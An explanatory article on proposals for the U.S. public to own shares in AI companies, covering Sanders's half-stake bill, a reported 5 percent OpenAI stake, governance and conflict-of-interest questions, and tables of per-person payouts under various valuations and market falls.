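In July the Financial Times reported early talks about a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. Other leading AI companies would also contribute 5 percent, and a government fund modeled on Alaska's would hold the shares, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join. In late August OpenAI was still reportedly considering the stake, according to Polcz and Bearer-Friend's *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026).

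A company with 100 shares would have to issue about 5.3 new ones to give the public 5 percent. The public's percentage would shrink whenever the company issued more shares, unless the deal included a matching rule like Sanders's. Without such a rule, if the company then sold 20 new shares, the public's stake would fall to about 4.2 percent.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach "another form of corruption", with AI companies bribing Trump to hold back regulation. They expect such deals to produce nonvoting shares or a revenue-sharing contract, which this administration or the next could cancel without consulting the public. There is no public evidence that OpenAI asked for anything in return. But it had reason to want the government's goodwill, since the White House had recently asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Officials negotiating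 for a share of the company would also be deciding when it could sell its products.

An act of Congress would make a deal more open and harder to cancel, and NBC Palm Springs reports that a deal of this size would probably need one. But the administration has before bought shares without new money from Congress. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, it has announced about 30 such deals, and it paid for 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel with money left over from a grant program. Donated shares would cost it nothing, but Congress would still have to approve any dividends paid out of the Treasury.

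### Who would cast the votes?

Under Sanders's bill, an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint its seven members, subject to Senate approval, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the House speaker. Some seats would be reserved for people with backgrounds in areas such as labor, AI, privacy or managing public funds. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one during their term or for five years afterward. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

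Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that Sanders modeled the commission on the Federal Reserve to shield it from political pressure, but it would have much less protection than the Fed. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president normally needs years to replace most of them. The commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the bill doesn't stagger them. The minority party would draw up none of the lists, so a party that held the White House and both chambers could pick all seven members if it filled three seats with sympathetic people from outside the party. The courts might also not uphold the limit on dismissals. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two federal boards with similar protection while their lawsuits continued, though it suggested that the Fed was a special case.

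The commission would have to put as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but earning a good return for the public isn't one of their listed goals. They could pursue the listed goals even when this hurt the company financially, and nobody could sue them for it. With half the votes, the fund could block almost anything the other shareholders wanted. It could usually pass its own proposals too, because some of the other shareholders wouldn't vote.

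These goals could reduce the dividends the fund is meant to pay. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that many public pension funds earn less than private funds because they have other priorities. Lower returns don't trouble Bearer-Friend and Polcz, for whom raising money is only one aim, but citizens who were counting on the dividends might object.

The bill also forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate how competing AI companies behave in the market. This is meant to protect competition, but it could hinder safety. If the commission wanted every company to delay a dangerous kind of model, any of them could object that this was coordination.

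The rules on openness contain a drafting mistake. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and a yearly report on what commissioners did as company directors. But another clause bars anyone who sits on an AI company's board from being a commissioner. As written, the yearly report would cover nobody, not even the fund's actual directors on those boards.

### Would a president abuse the shares?

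Dean Baker, whom Bruenig quotes, asks why any progressive would want to give Trump more power over business. He says Trump already uses the government to enrich his family and to make private companies, such as the broadcaster CBS, suppress criticism.

Bruenig replies that private ownership didn't protect CBS, in which the government has no stake. It didn't protect Anthropic either, when the administration forced the company to take its Fable model offline. He says Trump has done little with the businesses the government does own. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, Trump stopped managers from outsourcing some computing jobs. The government also has stakes in 29 companies, worth about $27 billion. Bruenig thinks the most significant use of these stakes was to stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant in Illinois.

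This shows that a president can bully a company without owning it, but ownership could still add to the president's power. Later in the same essay, Bruenig argues that ownership gives a government faster and more precise control than regulation does, again citing the computing jobs and the steel plant. The same control would help a president who wanted to misuse it. A president would also have more to gain from controlling an AI company than from controlling a power company. OpenAI says that a billion people use ChatGPT, and whoever controlled the company could influence what they read. A company can challenge a government order in court, but a request from its own directors may never become public.

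Baker's objection is weaker against a small, non-voting stake. But such a stake would give the public no say over safety or jobs, and Sanders considers that say one of the main reasons for owning shares.

### Owning what you regulate

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in whether it limited the release of an OpenAI model. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from failing. The bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout, but Congress could use other money, and voters who relied on the payments might well ask it to.

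Bruenig thinks critics of state ownership contradict themselves. They portray the state as a greedy investor when warning of too little regulation, and as a clumsy planner with no interest in profit when warning of too much. He says that whether the state uses its ownership to seek profit depends on what officials want. Norway's Equinor makes large profits for the state, while the U.S. Postal Service serves other purposes.

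Both warnings could be right, because a government could interfere in how a company treats its workers and still regulate its products leniently to protect the share price. A larger stake would give it more reason to be lenient. A safety rule that reduced a company's value by $10 billion would cost Sanders's fund $5 billion, but a fund with a 5 percent stake would lose only $500 million.

Norway's oil fund limits this problem by staying small in each company. It may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company and normally holds much less. It votes at shareholder meetings but does not run the companies. Its ethics rules mostly concern which companies' shares it may own. They exclude tobacco companies and makers of nuclear weapons, for example, and let the fund drop companies for serious misconduct, such as violating human rights.

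Even so, in November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions from the fund while a commission reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. If owning a few percent of a company can make a government reluctant to apply its own rules, owning half of several AI companies would be a much bigger temptation. Norway keeps its large stakes, such as the one in Equinor, outside the fund, whereas Sanders's fund would hold large stakes for public purposes and also pay dividends from them.

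### Building public AI instead

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier have argued for a different kind of public ownership, in which governments build their own AI models. Switzerland did this on a modest scale in 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing center released an open model called Apertus. A public model lets a government decide what data to use and how the model should behave, without negotiating with private shareholders. It also gives people who distrust private companies an alternative.

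Bearer-Friend and Polcz distinguish their tax from this sort of "public option", which would compete with private companies and leave them in private hands. A public model would cost taxpayers money, and unless it took customers from OpenAI and its rivals, their profits would still go to the same shareholders. A public stake in OpenAI would give the public some of those profits but leave people dependent on OpenAI's products. A government could do both, and use income from the shares to pay for the public model.

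## What AI shares would pay each person, and how far their value could fall

The plans for a fund of AI shares imply very different payments. The table shows the yearly payment per person at three values of the shares, assuming the 5 percent yearly payout in Sanders's bill and 340 million people, roughly the U.S. population.

| Shares in the fund | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
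| Sanders's bill, by his office's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| Sanders's bill, by Bruenig's estimate | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |

The OpenAI figure comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) and uses the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. If Anthropic also gave 5 percent, that would add about $13 per person, based on Anthropic's value after its first day on the stock market.

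Five percent is also Alaska's limit. At Norway's more cautious 3 percent, the $7 trillion fund would pay $618 each.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the $1 trillion fund in Bruenig's estimate for the People's Policy Project would come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. With OpenAI at $852 billion, the two total about $1.82 trillion, and a half stake in both would be worth $908 billion. Gemini, the third business he counts, would need to be worth only about $184 billion to bring the fund to $1 trillion.

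A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion. The U.S. Senate summary of the bill doesn't list them, but the bill's broad definition of an AI company covers far more than Bruenig's three businesses. Half of the chipmaker Nvidia alone would be worth about $1.8 trillion. The wider count fits the bill's text better, though nobody knows how investors would value the AI businesses that companies such as Google and Microsoft would have to split off.

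Share prices have also moved since June. Anthropic listed on November 19 at $83 a share and closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports that the price then fell to about $82 before rising above $110 on December 1. In the last week of that period, the value of half of Anthropic rose from about $740 billion to $990 billion, which would have raised a 5 percent payout on it from $109 to $146 per person.

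OpenAI is still unlisted. In September investors offered to buy in at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but the company wanted at least $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). Pejic says OpenAI later lowered its target to $1.25 trillion and doubts that a stock market listing would value it near that. With OpenAI at $852 billion to $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $110 a share, Bruenig's method now gives $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion, or about $210 to $240 per person, without counting Gemini.

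### What the bill promises

Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, reported that Sanders's fund would send every American $1,000 a year. Sanders's office wrote more carefully that the payout "could" provide over $1,000 each. The U.S. Senate bill doesn't guarantee anyone a check. It authorizes Congress to appropriate 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, but Congress would still have to pass a law releasing the money and could release less or none. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education, housing or the environment.

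Also, nobody would know the exact limit until the fiscal year was over, because the bill averages the fund's month-end values over the same year in which Congress is to spend the money. Alaska avoids this by using values from earlier years.

### Where the cash would come from

Under the bill, no payout may "require the sale" of the fund's shares. If the fund sold nothing, its cash would have to come from the dividends companies pay, which are small. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share, in the quarter that ended on October 25, but its quarterly dividend is 25 cents a share, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Those figures imply about 24 billion shares and $24 billion a year in dividends, which is 0.7 percent of Nvidia's $3.6 trillion value. A fund that owned half the company would get $12 billion a year toward a payout of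 $90 billion.

The AI developers have even less to distribute. By mid-2026 Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investments) overall, according to PitchBook (2026). OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, by Pejic's figures.

The fund's managers could choose to sell shares, because the bill only rules out forcing them to. If they sold 5 percent of the holding every year, a 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent in a decade, and the public's votes would shrink with it. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) concludes that the government can't keep using its shares for influence while also spending their value. Finding buyers could also be hard, because sales of $350 billion a year would be more than three times the record $107 billion that Anthropic raised around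 its listing.

Share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares, would ease the conflict that Cameron describes. The fund could supply half of the shares that Nvidia bought back and keep its stake at 50 percent. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter through buybacks and dividends. At that rate, the fund's half would be about $56 billion a year, well short of $90 billion. Buybacks also work only for companies with spare cash, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been raising money.

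The government could instead keep the shares and borrow money. Borrowing $350 billion a year would add $3.5 trillion to the national debt over ten years, before interest. As in Bruenig's borrowing plan, taxpayers would still owe the debt if the shares collapsed.

The fund's directors could instead press companies to pay larger dividends. But the other shareholders would get the same dividend on their half, so a company would have to pay out $2 for every $1 that reached the fund. At $110 a share, Anthropic would need to pay about $99 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Cameron adds that money paid to shareholders can't go into research, so high dividends would slow the growth the fund is meant to capture. The revenue shortfall might not last, since Pejic reports that revenue at both developers is growing by roughly 50 percent a quarter.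 After another year at that pace, Anthropic would take in about $86 billion a quarter and could afford the dividend if its costs grew much more slowly.

When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies made no profit, he answered, "We will see what happens." He added that the public couldn't lose money on shares it hadn't bought. He is right that there would be no purchase price to lose, but people who had come to count on the payments would lose them. His office is wrong to claim that if values fell, the companies would bear the losses, "not the federal government". Shareholders bear the loss when shares fall, and the government's fund would own half the shares.

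### If the shares lost half their value

Suppose the $7 trillion fund drops to $3.5 trillion and stays there. The bill's one-year average would soon cut the payout from $350 billion to $175 billion. A five-year average like Bruenig's would spread out the cut:

| Year after the fall | Payout with one-year average | Payout with five-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $175 billion ($515 each) | $315 billion ($926 each) |
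| 2 | $175 billion ($515 each) | $280 billion ($824 each) |
| 3 | $175 billion ($515 each) | $245 billion ($721 each) |
| 4 | $175 billion ($515 each) | $210 billion ($618 each) |
| 5 | $175 billion ($515 each) | $175 billion ($515 each) |

The slower cut is easier on households but takes more out of the fund. The first payout under the five-year average would be 9 percent of the fund's remaining value. Over the five years the fund would pay out an extra $350 billion, a tenth of that remaining value, and if it had to sell shares to do so, it would get the low price. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's oil fund, has asked how long such a fund can last "if markets fall and we spend more than we should", as quoted in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

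Both averages depend on how the shares are valued. The bill uses the market price for listed companies. For unlisted ones, the Treasury secretary would choose between the latest transaction price, an appraisal and any other reasonable method, and would have to update the figure at least once a year. The choice could matter a good deal for OpenAI. The fund's half of the company would support a payout of $63 per person at a valuation of $852 billion, and $110 at $1.5 trillion. A secretary who wanted bigger checks before an election could pick the method that gives a higher value.

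The latest transaction price is also least reliable in a slump. Pejic says OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", meaning it would now struggle to raise money at its target price, and a lower price would damage its reputation. A company in that position has good reason to delay selling shares. Until it sold some, the latest price would still be the old, higher one, and the fund could keep paying out 5 percent of wealth it no longer had.

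### What has to go right

The $7 trillion figure is based on the assumption that share prices would stay at their current level after the transfer. Cameron thinks they would fall, because the government would be taking half of each company partly to slow it down. The bill's share-matching rule would also make it harder for companies to raise money. If share prices fell by 30 percent, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and pay each person about $720.

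Large payments over the long run also require AI companies to keep the profits from AI. So far, much of the profit has gone to Nvidia, which sells the developers their chips. Sanders's bill would capture half of that, but a fund limited to the three businesses Bruenig counts would miss it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, doubts that the developers will easily make money, citing Chinese competition. If several companies sell similar models, they will have to cut prices, and the gains will go to their customers. A law firm might become very profitable by using cheap AI to do more work with fewer people, but the fund would own no share of the firm.

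Pejic expects the market to narrow to Anthropic and Google. Less competition would be good for their profits, but a fund that also owned half of OpenAI would hold a large stake in a company that had lost out. Owning shares in every competitor protects the fund against picking the wrong one, but not against a fall in the value of the whole industry.

### Would a broader fund be safer?

Even Norway's diversified fund is heavily exposed to AI. Zuckerman notes that seven big technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Tangen told the Norwegian news agency NTB that companies used to run into trouble for different reasons, but a single problem could now sink many of them at once (Digi.no's *Tangen*).

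*Stress testing*, by the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, estimates how much the fund would lose if spending on AI failed to raise productivity. Investors would then expect lower company payouts and demand a higher return for holding shares. In the portfolio the fund held at the end of 2025, shares would fall by 53 percent, while bonds would gain 10 percent as central banks cut interest rates. The fund as a whole would lose 35 percent, or 7.4 trillion kroner. A repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would cost the same portfolio about 30 percent.

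The managers test severe, unlikely scenarios, so their estimate is not a forecast. But it has worsened quickly. A similar test a year earlier produced a loss of 18 percent, and DW was still reporting that figure in August 2026. The fund then lost more than $160 billion, about 8 percent of its value, in just over four months, mainly on American companies, according to Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026).

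A $7 trillion fund with Norway's mix of assets would fall to $4.55 trillion in the stress test, enough to pay each person $669. If it held only shares and they fell by 53 percent, it would have $3.3 trillion and could pay each person $484. AI companies' shares would probably fall by more than the average share in a crash that those companies had caused, so an AI fund could easily do worse.

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, advised in September against limiting how much a broad fund may hold in AI. Its *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) argues that a limit on technology companies would miss businesses in other industries whose share prices also depend on AI. A limit on each company would become less effective whenever a company split in two. Since 1994, tighter limits on single companies would have produced lower returns, because the biggest companies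 kept growing. The bank acknowledges that American shares did poorly for about a decade after two earlier peaks in concentration, in the late 1960s and around 2000, but considers two cases too few to base a policy on.

Sanders's fund could spread its risk only by selling AI shares and buying others, and each sale would give up some of the votes he wants. OpenAI's more diversified fund would face less of this conflict, but a 5 percent stake would give it much less to invest.

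### Do AI shares insure workers?

AI shares are risky, but they could help protect workers against losing income to automation. Nolan, who opposes Sanders's fund, expects AI companies' profits to rise as the companies get better at automating jobs. If he's right, a fund that owned shares in them would pay out most when workers were losing most. Because wages and AI shares would tend to move in opposite directions, a worker with both would be safer than one who depended on wages alone.

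A fund of AI shares fails as insurance if AI replaces workers but competition keeps AI companies' profits low. People would then lose their wages while the fund had little to pay them. Some goods and services would be cheaper, but lower prices are little help to someone with no income. A fund that owned the whole market would do better if the businesses using AI kept the savings. If those businesses also had to pass the savings on to their customers, no fund of company shares would collect much.

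AI might also disappoint investors without replacing many workers. People would then have less need for this insurance, but a crash in AI shares could still cause a recession and put people out of work. Tangen has warned that Norway's tax revenue and its fund's contributions could shrink just as unemployment costs rise.

Even when the insurance works, it pays little to the people who need it. Everyone would get the same $1,030, which would replace less than 2 percent of the income from a lost $60,000 job. If the fund grew tenfold, the payment would replace about a sixth. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, points out that owning shares doesn't alone make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. Congress would have to choose to spend the money on displaced workers, which would leave less for everyone else's check.

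### Depending on AI profits

Nolan grants that Sanders's plan would halve the owners' potential wealth, but he fears that the payments would give the public an "investor mentality". He thinks everyone would then have a reason to tolerate lost jobs, damage to education and even dangerous AI, and he calls that a public relations coup for the industry. As evidence, he cites union pension trustees, who he says find it hard to put their principles ahead of their investments.

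Larger payments would make that pressure stronger. Nobody would give up much to protect $6 a year. With a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that lowered AI companies' values by 10 percent would eventually cost a family of four about $410 a year, which is enough for a politician to campaign on. The same rule would cost the family much less if the fund were spread across the whole market.

Nolan would rather regulate AI companies strictly and tax them. He argues that the federal government can send people money without owning any shares, because it issues the currency and inflation is the real limit on its spending. Taxing the companies would avoid telling voters they were investors. But if Congress used the tax to pay for something voters valued, they would still have a reason to want AI profits to stay high.
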